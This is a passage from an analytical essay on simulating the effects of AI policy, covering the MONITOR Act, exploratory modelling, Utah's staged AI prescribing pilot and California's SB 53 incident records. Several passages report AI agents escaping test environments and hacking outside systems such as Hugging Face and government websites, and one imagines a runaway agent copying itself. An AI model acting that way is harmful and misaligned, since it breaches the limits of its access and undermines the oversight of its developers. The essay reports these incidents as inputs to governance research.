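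In their review, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn that agents with varied profiles may still drift towards an average persona and an artificial consensus. They consider language-model agents well suited to serious games and role-play, where the aim is a plausible story. They also accept using these agents to explore hypotheses, if the pattern observed persists with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different language model. But they think current methods do not support precise forecasts of a policy's impact.

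Taillandier and colleagues recommend explaining causes with hybrids, in which a language model makes limited decisions inside a conventional simulation. The hybrid should also explain more than simple rules would, which is a demanding condition. In the simulated market for AI models, developers that followed written rules produced nearly the same pattern of results as those played by a language model. Taillandier and colleagues also warn of "physics washing", in which a carefully built environment lends credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has validated. The insurance simulation is open to this criticism, since its detailed accounts and contracts do not show that Qwen3-8B buys insurance as a company would.

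### Companies are harder than people

A company is made up of many people, and its response to a law may depend on a dispute between its lawyers and engineers, a promise to an investor or the cost of breaking a contract. A language model told to act as the company's chief executive produces a decision without simulating the process that would have led to it.

The research on simulated people offers limited help with simulating firms. Park and colleagues' method relies on detailed accounts from the individuals they simulated, and an AI company is unlikely to describe its strategy as candidly as a volunteer describes their life. Interviews also failed to improve the simulation of choices with money at stake, the kind companies make most often. Ye and colleagues deliberately exclude simulations whose agents represent states or other collective bodies.

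Larooij and Törnberg's review includes a simulation in which language models played countries at war. The simulation's builders asked experts to judge the models' decisions and compared the simulated alliances with the historical ones. They tested versions with and without the countries' names, but even without them a language model may recognise a famous war from other details.

A better test would use decisions that companies made after the language model's training ended. Researchers could give the model what was publicly known about each company just before a new rule took effect, have it predict how the company would respond, and compare that with what the company did. They should also compare the model's predictions with a simple baseline, such as assuming that each company will do what it did last time. The sample would be small because there are few leading AI developers, but privacy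 or financial rules could provide many more cases.

### Rating stories instead of simulating a population

Language models can also help assess AI policies without standing in for people or firms. Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, had GPT-4 write short stories about harms from AI, then rewrite them as if a transparency rule in the European Union's AI Act were in force. They asked 234 people to rate the stories. The participants thought the rule would reduce harm to work and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security.

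In a later study, a language model also replaced the human raters. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) examined political manipulation, unemployment and media sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested actions to reduce these harms, including 31 for political manipulation. Those 31 actions can be combined into more than two billion different policy packages.

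Each package goes through these steps:

1. A language model rewrites three stories about the harm as if the package were in force.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini rates how severe and widespread the harm is in the original and rewritten stories, on scales from 1 to 5.
3. The program calculates a score for the package:

score = α × (fall in perceived harm) − β × (cost) + γ × (public support).

The cost figures come from a panel of the researchers themselves, and the public support figures come from earlier surveys. The weights α, β and γ let a policymaker decide how much each part counts. A genetic algorithm then searches for good packages. It starts with a random set, combines parts of the packages that score well, makes occasional random changes and repeats.

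When the formula counted only harm, the best packages had 11 actions on average and lowered perceived severity by 1.76 points. When it gave harm, cost and public support equal weight, the best packages usually had a single action and lowered perceived severity by 1.28 points. Part of this difference arises because the formula adds up the actions' costs but averages their public support. Adding an action always raises the cost, but it raises support only if the action is more popular than the package's average.

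One action alone achieved nearly three-quarters of the reduction that all 11 achieved together. The other ten may add little, or the language model may write a happier story whenever its prompt mentions a sensible policy. Rewriting the stories with an irrelevant policy in the prompt would help to distinguish these explanations.

Barnett and colleagues compared o3-mini's ratings of 18 stories with those of 109 people and found correlations of 0.79 for the severity of the harm and 0.71 for how widespread it was. This supports using the model to estimate the public's average reaction, although individual raters of an earlier, larger set of stories agreed very little with one another.

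Even if the ratings are accurate, they measure perceived harm, as Barnett and colleagues make clear. The method does not simulate a population of interacting agents, so developers look for loopholes and regulators run out of money only if the language model happens to write that into the story. It therefore cannot produce the kind of emergent behaviour that Farmer and Foley wanted to study. It can narrow a long list of proposals to a few that deserve closer examination, which is how Barnett and colleagues intend policymakers to use it.

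### When the agents are the real subjects

The doubts about realism largely disappear when a rule is meant for AI agents. Suppose a regulator wants to limit how AI agents bid against one another in an online market. Researchers can put the same models in a test market, with the same tools and instructions that businesses give them, so they don't need to show that a language model behaves like a person.

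This changes how to interpret some earlier results. If GPT-5.2 stops cooperating when its instructions are formatted as a list, it is a poor stand-in for a human player. But if companies use GPT-5.2 to negotiate, a regulator would want to know that formatting can affect how it behaves in the market.

At least in the test market, researchers can also run a population of AI agents with and without the rule and observe both outcomes, which they could not do with New York's lockdown.

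Even a test that uses exact copies of the real agents may soon be out of date, because companies replace their models every few months. The human owners may also rewrite the agents' instructions or switch to another model once a rule takes effect, so the Lucas critique still applies to the owners.

A small study of a live platform reveals another difficulty. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026) examined AITRAP, where 22 agents running on different language models earn credits by adding steps to one another's reasoning. The agents produced about 96,000 steps over nine days in October 2026. Lei Zhenbing, the first author, created the platform. This gave the researchers full access to its data but also a conflict of interest, which they disclose.

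AITRAP had announced a tenfold reward, equivalent to 200 credits, for work that extended a line of reasoning. The code paid a bonus of 180 credits, but only under conditions that the announcement did not explain. Lei and Lei inferred one of these conditions from 354 cases. An agent whose step attracted a follow-up from another agent received the bonus only if someone else then built on that follow-up. None of the 301 cases that failed this condition earned the bonus, while 36 of the 53 that met it did. Lei and Lei could not explain why the other 17 did not.

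An agent that believed the announcement would try to write steps that others would continue, but the code rewarded steps whose continuations attracted further work. The platform's public rules page also still listed the old rewards for some types of step after the code had changed.

The study provides much weaker evidence about the effects of the new incentives. The four most active agents' share of activity fell from 97% to 49%, but the platform had changed its taxes, its rewards and the way agents chose their actions, all within two days. Lei and Lei therefore do not attribute the fall to any one change. A separate AI agent checked their analysis using the same public data, which is not an independent replication.

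A platform's announced rule can differ from its actual rule whether or not language models behave like people and firms. In most simulations, the program applies the rule that the modeller describes. On a real platform, different people may write the announcement and the code. Researchers who test a rule for AI agents should therefore use the code that will pay or penalise those agents, and check it again whenever the platform changes it.

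## Case: government approval before an AI model is released

Legislators usually have to judge a rule before anyone can try it on a working market. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced on 3 December 2026, would require developers of advanced AI models to get government approval before releasing them. The bill is days old, so this case is about what a simulation would need to test it.

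### What the bill would do

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the MONITOR Act with two other bills. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
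| Main requirement | A licence before release | No binding federal safety standards | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |

In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. Testing by outside organisations is a separate arrangement that a simulation would have to represent differently.

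Hashim and colleagues do not give the MONITOR Act's penalties or the point at which a model counts as advanced. A modeller would have to take both from the bill and then vary them, since Congress may amend either.

The bill is a long way from becoming law. Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Schiff will almost certainly have to reintroduce his in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

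### The world without the bill

A counterfactual test also needs a run without the bill, in which developers would still face some checks. In early June, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most advanced ones (Roll Call, 2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to develop AI more slowly, OpenAI paused training of its strongest models, and leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump. A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

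A modeller should compare the MONITOR Act with two alternatives, one in which today's voluntary checks continue and one in which they collapse. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If the simulated world without the bill had no reviews, the simulation would credit the bill with checks that already take place. But the voluntary checks may not last. Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the month he signed the accord.

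A licence that applies only at release comes too late to prevent incidents during testing. Lau and colleagues report that AI agents broke into outside systems, including government websites, while companies were testing them. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, so a simulation that starts at the release date could not show the difference between the two bills.

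### Sorting the inputs

A simulation of the bill would need at least eight inputs. Only two have solid records, and both records cover past behaviour.

| Input | Status | Where the numbers could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Release schedules | Measured for past models | Developers' dated announcements; Lau and colleagues for OpenAI's pause in training |
| Open-weight releases | Dates measured; effect on the licence unknown | The dates on which developers published each model |
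| Compliance costs | Estimable | Developers' spending on the outside auditors they must now hire |
| Evaluation accuracy | Estimable for known faults | Trials in which researchers plant faults in a model and count how many the evaluators find |
| Enforcement | Partly estimable | The fine in the bill, and the regulator's budget and staff |
| Foreign competitors | Their lag is estimable; their response is unknown | Test scores of US and foreign models released around the same time |
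| Relocation | Unknown | No US developer has yet faced a federal licence |
| Harm prevented | Unknown | Nobody can observe the harm that a blocked model would have done |

Even the measured inputs are open to the Lucas critique, because developers chose their release dates when they did not need a licence. Under the bill, they might release fewer, larger upgrades to save on evaluations, or many small ones that each stay below the licensing threshold.

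Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A regulator can refuse to license a new one, but it cannot recall a model that people have already copied. Developers' incentive to move abroad depends on which models need a licence. If every model offered to Americans needs one, a developer gains little by moving unless it also gives up its American customers.

Enforcement depends partly on how quickly the evaluators work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, in which a federal centre must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may go ahead if it misses a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement binds developers only in proportion to the centre's capacity to evaluate models. If developers submit 20 models a year and the evaluators can finish 15,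 five models a year are released unevaluated under this proposal, whereas under a licence with no deadline those five have to wait and the backlog grows by five every year.

The size of the fine matters less if developers doubt they will have to pay it. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) lists the certainty and severity of penalties among the factors that should shape an AI law. A developer that expects to gain $200 million by releasing a model without approval will be deterred by a $500 million fine only if it thinks the chance of paying is above 40%. A public release is easy to detect, so developers will mostly doubt whether the regulator can prove that the model needed a licence. That question may take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, there is still no settled definition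 of the "critical" incidents that companies must report.

The date a law takes effect is also uncertain. Colorado enacted an AI law in May 2024 and, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, later delayed its provisions until at least June 2026. A simulation that applies the law from the day it passes would overstate its early effect.

A modeller has to define harm before counting how much was prevented. For example, *The Frontier Act* (2026), in a July version from the Office of Rep. Trahan, sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. A program can count such incidents, but AI has caused too few, if any, to estimate how often it will cause them.

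Agent-based simulation is best suited to the parts of the bill that depend on how the parties respond to one another. For example, developers who can choose their own verification organisation have a reason to pick a lenient one, and the organisations have a reason to be lenient to win their business. Standards could then fall across the market even though no organisation set out to lower them.

### Running a policy through many possible worlds

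Analysts speak of deep uncertainty when people cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or even on how the system works. In exploratory modelling, the modeller runs each policy with thousands of combinations of the unknown inputs, because a single run with a best guess for each input would hide the disagreement. The aim is to find policies that do acceptably well in most combinations, and to identify the conditions under which each policy fails.

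A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the net benefit of evaluating one model before its release is

p × a × (1 − s) × H − C,

where each unknown has three possible values:

- p, the chance that the model is dangerous, is 0.1%, 1% or 10%.
- a, the chance that the evaluation catches a dangerous model, is 30%, 60% or 90%.
- s, the share of the harm that happens anyway through foreign, relocated or open-weight models, is 10%, 50% or 90%.
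- H, the harm that a dangerous model does, is $1 billion, $10 billion or $100 billion.

The evaluation and the delay together cost $50 million (C). When every unknown is set to its middle value, the evaluation prevents an average of $30 million in harm, for a net loss of $20 million. An analyst who ran only this case would reject the policy.

The four unknowns have 81 combinations, and the evaluation is worth its cost in 31 of them. The reason becomes clear when the combinations are grouped by expected harm, p × H:

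- Below $100 million, the evaluation is never worth its cost.
- At $100 million, it is worth its cost in 6 of 27 combinations.
- At $1 billion or more, it is worth its cost in 25 of 27.

Leakage to other models has a smaller effect. The evaluation is worthwhile in 15 of 27 combinations when a tenth of the harm happens anyway through other models, and in 7 when nine-tenths does.

Another option is a lighter check that costs $10 million and catches half as many dangerous models. The last row of the table shows each policy's largest regret, the most it can fall short of the best policy under the same conditions.

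| | No evaluation | Light check | Full evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations in which it beats no evaluation | – | 42 of 81 | 31 of 81 |
| Combinations in which it is the best of the three | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| Largest regret | $8.05 billion | $4.01 billion | $50 million |

Compared with doing nothing, the light check comes out ahead more often than the full evaluation does. But the full evaluation can never be a mistake of more than about $50 million, while the light check can miss a disaster. Either policy could therefore be called robust. A legislator has to decide whether it is worse to burden developers needlessly or to let a catastrophe through, because the simulation can't determine that.

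The share of combinations in which the full evaluation is worth its cost, 31 out of 81, depends on which values the modeller chose to test, so it is not a probability. Adding a possible harm of $1 trillion would change it to 57 out of 108. The results are more useful for showing under which assumptions the policy fails. Here they suggest that legislators who disagree about the bill probably disagree about the expected harm, and that more precise figures for compliance costs would not settle the argument.

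### What exploratory modelling has produced for AI governance

A detailed proposal for applying this method to AI governance recommends an agent-based model of developers, regulators and the public. The model would have four parts: the uncertainties, such as the pace of AI progress and the number of secret laboratories; the policies a government can choose, such as licences; the rules linking causes to effects; and the outcomes people care about.

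The computer would first look for scenarios with bad outcomes, then search for combinations of policies that do well in them. It would keep a combination if no other does better on one outcome, such as safety, without doing worse on another, such as the cost of compliance. Finally, it would test the remaining combinations in tens of thousands of other scenarios.

So far, the proposal consists of an outline and two rough sketches, one about fairness and one about existential risk, with no working model or results. The modeller still has to write the rules for how developers behave, which is the hardest part of the work. Varying the numbers cannot reveal a mechanism that the program lacks, so if simulated developers have no way to split a large upgrade into several small ones, the loophole will not appear in any of the tens of thousands of runs.

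In 2026, researchers built a working model of how governments might come to limit or pause AI development. They used system dynamics, which tracks totals, such as the overall level of AI capability, and how fast they change. In their model, AI progress speeds up further progress. It also causes harm, which angers the public and leads to regulation, while industry lobbying holds regulation back. Most quantities run from 0 to 1, and a capability of 1 stands for artificial general intelligence.

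The clearest result comes from a smaller companion model of a self-reinforcing process and the limits on it. Two equations reproduce it. Let C be capability and L the strength of the limits:

- increase in C per year = g × (C − L)
- increase in L per year = k × (C − L)

The gap between capability and the limits then changes at a rate of (g − k) times its size. If k is smaller than g, the gap widens and capability grows exponentially. If they are equal, capability grows linearly. If k is larger, capability levels off.

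The level at which capability stops rising depends heavily on how fast the limits respond. Suppose capability starts at 1, the limits start at 0 and g is 0.5. Capability then levels off at 2 if k is 1, and at 6 if k is 0.6. This supports the researchers' argument that governments should shorten the path from an incident to a response, and that even a modest transparency law could be valuable if it did so. But k combines public anger, lobbying and legislative delay in a single number that nobody has measured.

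The researchers have published the model, its documentation and a set of causal stories, but they have not yet varied the inputs systematically to see which results hold. They also reconsidered the model's logic when an outcome seemed implausible to them. This can catch mistakes, but it can also remove the surprises that make a simulation worth running. For example, Schelling's grid model showed that mild preferences could segregate a city, and a researcher who found that implausible might have changed the model to remove the result.

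In their defence, the researchers regard the diagram of causes as the main product and the simulated curves mostly as a consistency check. But the model still cannot test the MONITOR Act, because it has no individual developers who could apply for a licence, move abroad or choose a lenient verifier.

### Utah's staged trial

A government can also try a rule on a small scale. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes how supervision loosens in stages:

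1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription.
2. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

A pilot like this answers some questions better than any simulation could. Because it involves real patients and doctors, the state can observe how often the AI makes mistakes and how carefully busy physicians check its work, instead of guessing. The first stage is particularly informative because physicians can record each prescription that needs changing, which lets the state measure the AI's error rate while doctors can still correct errors before they reach patients.

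The number of patients limits what the pilot can detect. If none of n patients suffers a particular kind of harm, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. If a harm affects one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 500 patients has about a 95% chance of seeing no cases.

That may be good enough for acne cream, but not for a model that might help someone kill more than 50 people, because the first failure would already be the disaster the law was meant to prevent. A government also could not let developers release some possibly dangerous models unevaluated to find out how much harm evaluation prevents. A pilot would reveal little about foreign competitors or relocation, because developers might move abroad over a permanent law but not over a small, temporary trial.

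There are also too few frontier developers to run a comparison like the Tick Size Pilot, which had about 1,200 stocks in its control group. Utah can treat each patient as a separate case, but a single frontier model may reach millions of people at once.

### A trial run for the licence

The first stage of the Utah pilot suggests a safe way to test part of the MONITOR Act. During the current voluntary reviews, evaluators could record whether they would have approved each model, but their verdicts would have no legal force. Researchers could later compare these verdicts with the problems found after release. They would learn how long reviews take, how often evaluators disagree and how many ordinary faults evaluators miss. Developers who volunteer may be more careful than others, so the results might be too favourable.

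Modellers could also use these records to test a simulation, by calibrating it to the first few reviews and forecasting the later ones. If Congress then passed a licensing law, modellers could publish predictions before it took effect, such as the average wait for a decision, the number of models released in the following year and the share of developers that switch to a different verifier. They could then ask all four questions for a simulated policy test, including whether the simulation predicted an intervention's effect in advance.

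The predictions about waiting times and release dates would be easier to score than those about the number of catastrophes prevented, because waiting times and release dates would be public or easy to obtain. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the law had worked or that it had not been necessary.

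## What the cases share and where the analogy with markets breaks

Nobody has yet simulated the MONITOR Act, so the table applies the four questions for a simulated policy test only to the other cases. Each of the three models fitted to national or city data has its own row.

| Case | Does it reproduce patterns its builders did not fit it to? | Does the result survive other assumptions? | Has it forecast new data? | Has it predicted an intervention's effect in advance? |
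|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowing limits | Yes, very large price falls | Not under every trading rule | No | No |
| Nasdaq's tick size | Yes, very large price changes | The effect on prices depends on the number of parasitic traders | No | Yes, though mostly in loose terms |
| UK mortgage limits | Some, such as the link between credit and prices | Price cycles depend on how households form expectations | No | No |
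| UK output in lockdown | Many differences between industries | No, the size of the fall varies greatly | Yes, for one quarter | Only together with the pandemic's other effects |
| New York closures | Yes, including job losses by industry | The direction does, but the size depends on fear | No | No |
| AI trust game | Not tested | Not with a fixed-budget regulator or with every language model | No | No |
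| Private AI benchmarks | Not tested | The broad finding does, but the list of affected benchmarks changes | No | No |
| AI insurance | Some, such as larger firms using more AI | The direction held in limited checks, but the size is uncertain | No | No |

### What the better-tested models have in common

Only the Nasdaq and UK output models have entries other than "no" in the last two columns. One imitates individual dealers and the other has a single firm for each industry, but in both cases the rule took effect on a known date, real figures appeared within months, and the modellers had committed to predictions before seeing those figures. Researchers could test a simulation of AI policy in the same way, so the "no" entries for the AI cases partly reflect how new those simulations are.

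Results also tend to hold under different assumptions when they come from a constraint rather than a choice. Thurner and colleagues call the forced selling in their market "a mechanical effect" that would occur whether traders were sophisticated or naive. Similarly, the effect of hiding a benchmark's questions follows largely from the arithmetic of scoring. The results of the trust game and the insurance market depend much more on what a language model decides. Replacing the decision-maker changed how many users trusted AI and how many firms bought insurance.

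The AI simulations also rely more on invented inputs. Dave and colleagues grade their assumptions, and some are calibrated or anchored to outside data, but every score in their market depends on the hand-set benchmark weights. They place their own evidence on the lower levels of a hierarchy whose top level is predicting new real-world data.

### The case for simulating AI policy

Advocates of simulation in AI governance mostly claim less for it than Farmer and Foley did. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that laws assigning duties to AI systems by risk category have a weakness, which is that they assume companies will respond predictably. A company may split a system into parts that each fall below a threshold, or pass the risky step to a customer. Compliance then rises while the harm moves to where regulators do not watch. Simulation lets legislators look for such responses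 before a law takes effect, and Paz writes that its value lies "not in prediction, but in revealing unintended consequences".

The argument for using simulation to find loopholes is a good one. A legislator who drafts a law without a model still relies on assumptions about how developers will respond, and writing a program requires stating them. If the simulation finds a loophole, a lawyer can check whether it exists by reading the bill, without having to trust the rest of the model.

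The argument becomes less convincing when advocates borrow evidence from other fields. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) draws its evidence from a framework for studying why engineering students drop out, which includes an agent-based simulation of university policies. Paz argues that the framework's methods carry over because universities and the AI industry both have feedback, strategic behaviour and effects out of proportion to their causes. These features, which epidemics and stock markets also have, are a reason to simulate AI policy, but a modeller can't infer from them what rules an AI developer follows. Paz also concedes that AI regulation is too new, and its data too fragmented, for research comparable to that on universities.

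### Two models with the same record

Finding a possible side effect is easier than choosing a number, such as the size of a fine. Suppose an industry has 100 developers, 50 of them buy safety audits, and the fine for operating without an audit is 5. The regulator wants to know what would happen if the fine rose to 6.

In model A, the developers' audit costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 10. A developer buys an audit if the fine is at least as large as the cost.

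In model B, 50 developers always buy audits, perhaps because their customers insist. The other 50 have costs of 10.1, 10.2 and so on up to 15. Going without an audit looks worse as audits become more common, so each of these developers buys one if

fine + 0.1 × (number of other developers with audits) ≥ cost.

Both models match the record. At a fine of 5, model A produces 50 audits. Model B also stops at 50, because the cheapest audit among the remaining developers costs 10.1 and the pressure to buy it is only 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10.

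If the fine rises to 6, model A produces 60 audits. In model B, the pressure rises to 11, and the ten developers with costs up to 11 buy audits. Their audits raise the pressure to 12, so ten more developers buy audits, and this continues until all 100 have them.

To get all 100 developers audited, the regulator would also have to set different fines in the two models, 10 in model A but only 5.1 in model B. This is an example of equifinality, and running either model with more seeds would not resolve the difference.

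Other evidence could distinguish the two models. If the fine was once 4, model A implies that 40 developers had audits at the time, while model B implies 50. The regulator could also ask developers without audits for price quotes, which would be between 5.1 and 10 in model A and above 10 in model B. Or it could raise the fine to 5.1 and wait, which would produce one extra audit in model A and eventually 50 in model B.

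### A handful of frontier developers

Economists often assume that surprises at individual firms cancel out across an economy. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) argues that this reasoning fails when a few firms are very large. Surprises at the 100 largest US firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. Far fewer than 100 developers build the most advanced AI models, so surprises at individual developers may not cancel out either.

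The problem is worse with four companies. Suppose each developer independently has a probability p of delaying its next model because of a new law. The share of the market affected then has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)) × √(s₁² + s₂² + …),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the developers' market shares. If p is a half and the shares are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the average share affected is 50% and the standard deviation is 27 percentage points. With 300 equal companies, the standard deviation would be about 3 points. A modeller who knew each large developer's probability exactly would still be unable to forecast the total with much confidence.

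One run of the simulated market for AI models shows how much can depend on a single company. The leading developer gained market share for about two years, then lost 36 percentage points in one month after a critical incident. The regulator ordered an audit five months later.

The borrowing model had only ten funds, but they had little discretion once they reached their limits. Thurner and colleagues also ran the market for tens of thousands of periods, so good and bad luck averaged out, whereas a legislator will see only one history of AI. Simulation is therefore better suited to the mechanical parts of an AI law, such as the queue for government evaluations, than to a developer's decision to move abroad.

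For decisions like that, researchers could use role-play exercises, like the wargames that armed forces have long used. Participants play executives and officials, and a referee works out the consequences of their moves. Former lawyers and policy staff from AI companies, who have experience of how a company reaches a decision, could play with a licensing law in force while a second group played without it.

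Such exercises are slow, and the players have no real money at stake. They can reveal tactics that companies might use, but they give only a rough estimate of how often companies would use them. If a fifth of all groups would try a tactic, ten exercises, each with a different group, have an 89% chance of revealing it. But if two of the ten groups use it, the 95% confidence interval for its true frequency runs from about 3% to 56%. A modeller could add the tactics that emerge to a program and vary how often its agents use them.

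### Companies played by their own models

Another approach is to have each company's own language model play that company. *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026) describes a game about the race to build artificial general intelligence. Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek.

Each turn represents a year. The companies can send one another short messages, and each chooses up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying its government or reducing a competitor's influence. A panel of language models checks the proposed moves, and another panel judges the results. A company's score is

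w₁ × (0.34 × computing power + 0.33 × capital + 0.33 × influence) + w₂ × alignment score,

where the alignment score is the panel's judgement of how well the company behaved that year.

The weights w₁ and w₂ heavily influenced the outcome in dozens of three-year test runs. When resources counted for more, companies bought computing power and invested. When alignment counted for more, they communicated more honestly and showed restraint. A modeller who chooses the weights therefore largely determines the result. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L call the game a proof of concept and say it needs more and longer runs before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

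A company's own language model may also be no better a stand-in for its management than any other model. One check would be to swap the models between companies. If Claude played OpenAI much as it plays Anthropic, the results would reflect the model's tendencies more than the company's position. The judging also needs a check, because every panel includes Claude, GPT and Gemini but never DeepSeek's model.

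The design would become more realistic if companies let their own models advise them on regulation. Buscemi and colleagues similarly present their trust game partly as a study of how AI agents might respond if organisations used them to help draft governance guidelines.

### Short records and disclosure laws

Researchers who study stock markets have decades of prices and a list of stylised facts. AI policy has neither, but new laws are beginning to create records. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to disclose safety information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and co-authors, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law is meant to ease an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in bad policies, while those that wait for evidence may leave the public exposed to serious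 risks.

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), provides for several records that a modeller could use:

| Record | Who receives it | Possible use in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, which the developer reviews every year | The public, with redactions | How developers change their own safety rules |
| Transparency report for each new model | The public, with redactions | Release dates and the use of outside evaluators |
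| Report of a critical safety incident, usually within 15 days | State officials | How often serious incidents happen |
| Summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its models, usually every three months | State officials | Risks that arise before release |
| Yearly summary of incidents, from January 2027 | The legislature and the governor, without developers' names | The overall trend |

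The most useful records for calibration are confidential. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so an outside modeller will see only combined figures. A state agency could avoid this problem by running the simulation itself or by giving approved researchers secure access.

The incident reports will also miss important events. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider this serious enough to be reportable under the law. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. But the same incident was reportable under the European Union's AI Act, according to Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. A simulation calibrated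 to California's reports could therefore include fewer incidents for 2026 than one calibrated to European reports.

California may soon widen its definition of an incident. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include more incident reporting. That would improve the data, but the number of reports would jump even if AI became no more dangerous, so modellers would need the state to keep counting incidents under the old definition as well.

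New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that Illinois requires outside evaluations, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used them. Researchers often use such differences between states to estimate a law's effect, but California cannot serve as an unaffected control group here because the same few companies operate in both states, and Californians also get the models evaluated for Illinois.

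Researchers can also test a simulation against many laws at once. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) introduces PolicyCast, a data set of 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. A simulation receives only evidence dated before each decision, then predicts whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether it will help or harm them. The data set gives modellers far more cases than the history of any one law.

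PolicyCast keeps official outcomes, such as whether a law passed, separate from assessments that a language model extracted from the expert analyses. An expert's view of who will benefit from a law is itself a prediction, so a high score on questions about those assessments would show only that the simulation agrees with experts. Data leakage is a risk here too, unless the decisions came after the language model's training ended.

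### Harms without precedent

Financial crashes are rare, but economists can compare simulated crashes with real ones. There have been few if any real AI incidents on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic, which is the same threshold used in the July version of the FRONTIER Act.

Near misses are more common. The Governor of California's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. A modeller could use them to estimate how often models escape, but they reveal much less about how often an escape leads to catastrophe. If 30 escapes have ended without one, the rule used for Utah's pilot gives an upper limit of about 10% on the risk per escape, with 95% confidence. At 100 escapes a year, that limit would still allow about ten catastrophes.

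Some parts of a law are worth comparing even when nobody knows how likely a disaster is. Suppose copies of a runaway AI agent double every day until the developer reports it and the authorities shut it down. A report after 24 hours, California's limit when lives are in imminent danger, would leave two copies for each original. New York's limit of 72 hours would leave eight, and California's usual limit of 15 days would leave about 33,000. The doubling rate is invented, but a modeller could vary it and include the burden of false alarms to see when a shorter deadline is worthwhile.

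### Behaviour that changes with capability

The Lucas critique concerns how behaviour changes when policy changes. With AI, behaviour can also change while policy stays the same, because more capable models give developers, users and criminals new options. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* cites estimates that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every five to ten months. At that rate, two years of data would span a 5-fold to 28-fold increase in training compute, and the earliest observations may no longer describe the industry.

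Growth also brings more companies under the same law. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that now uses a tenth of that amount would cross the threshold in about 17 to 33 months if it kept up with the trend.

Governments can change position even faster. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 found that powers to shut down dangerous models had lost support, and that none of the newer state bills it examined included such powers. In November, California's government recommended giving the state power to order emergency shutdowns. A simulation of the legislature calibrated to the bills of early 2026 would probably have ruled out such a recommendation.

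Modellers can reduce the problem by forecasting only a few months ahead and recalibrating often. They can also let AI capability change what agents can do. In the simulated market for AI models, developers have the same three ways to spend their money however capable their AI becomes. A modeller could instead allow a developer to replace its safety reviewers with AI once the AI's agentic skill passed a certain level. The modeller would have to guess that level, but could vary it to see whether a policy's success depended on it.

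For simulations in which language models play the agents, DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L suggest repeating the same scenarios with each new model. This would show whether newer models cooperate more or less than older ones, but not whether companies are becoming more or less cooperative.

### Developers who can read the model

Banks and stock exchanges also lobby over the rules that govern them, so AI differs only in degree. But frontier developers are few, and they hold much of the expertise that a regulator needs. They can read a published simulation, find the assumption that drives its result and argue for a different one. In the audit example, a developer that wanted a low fine would have good reason to promote model B, which fits the record just as well as model A.

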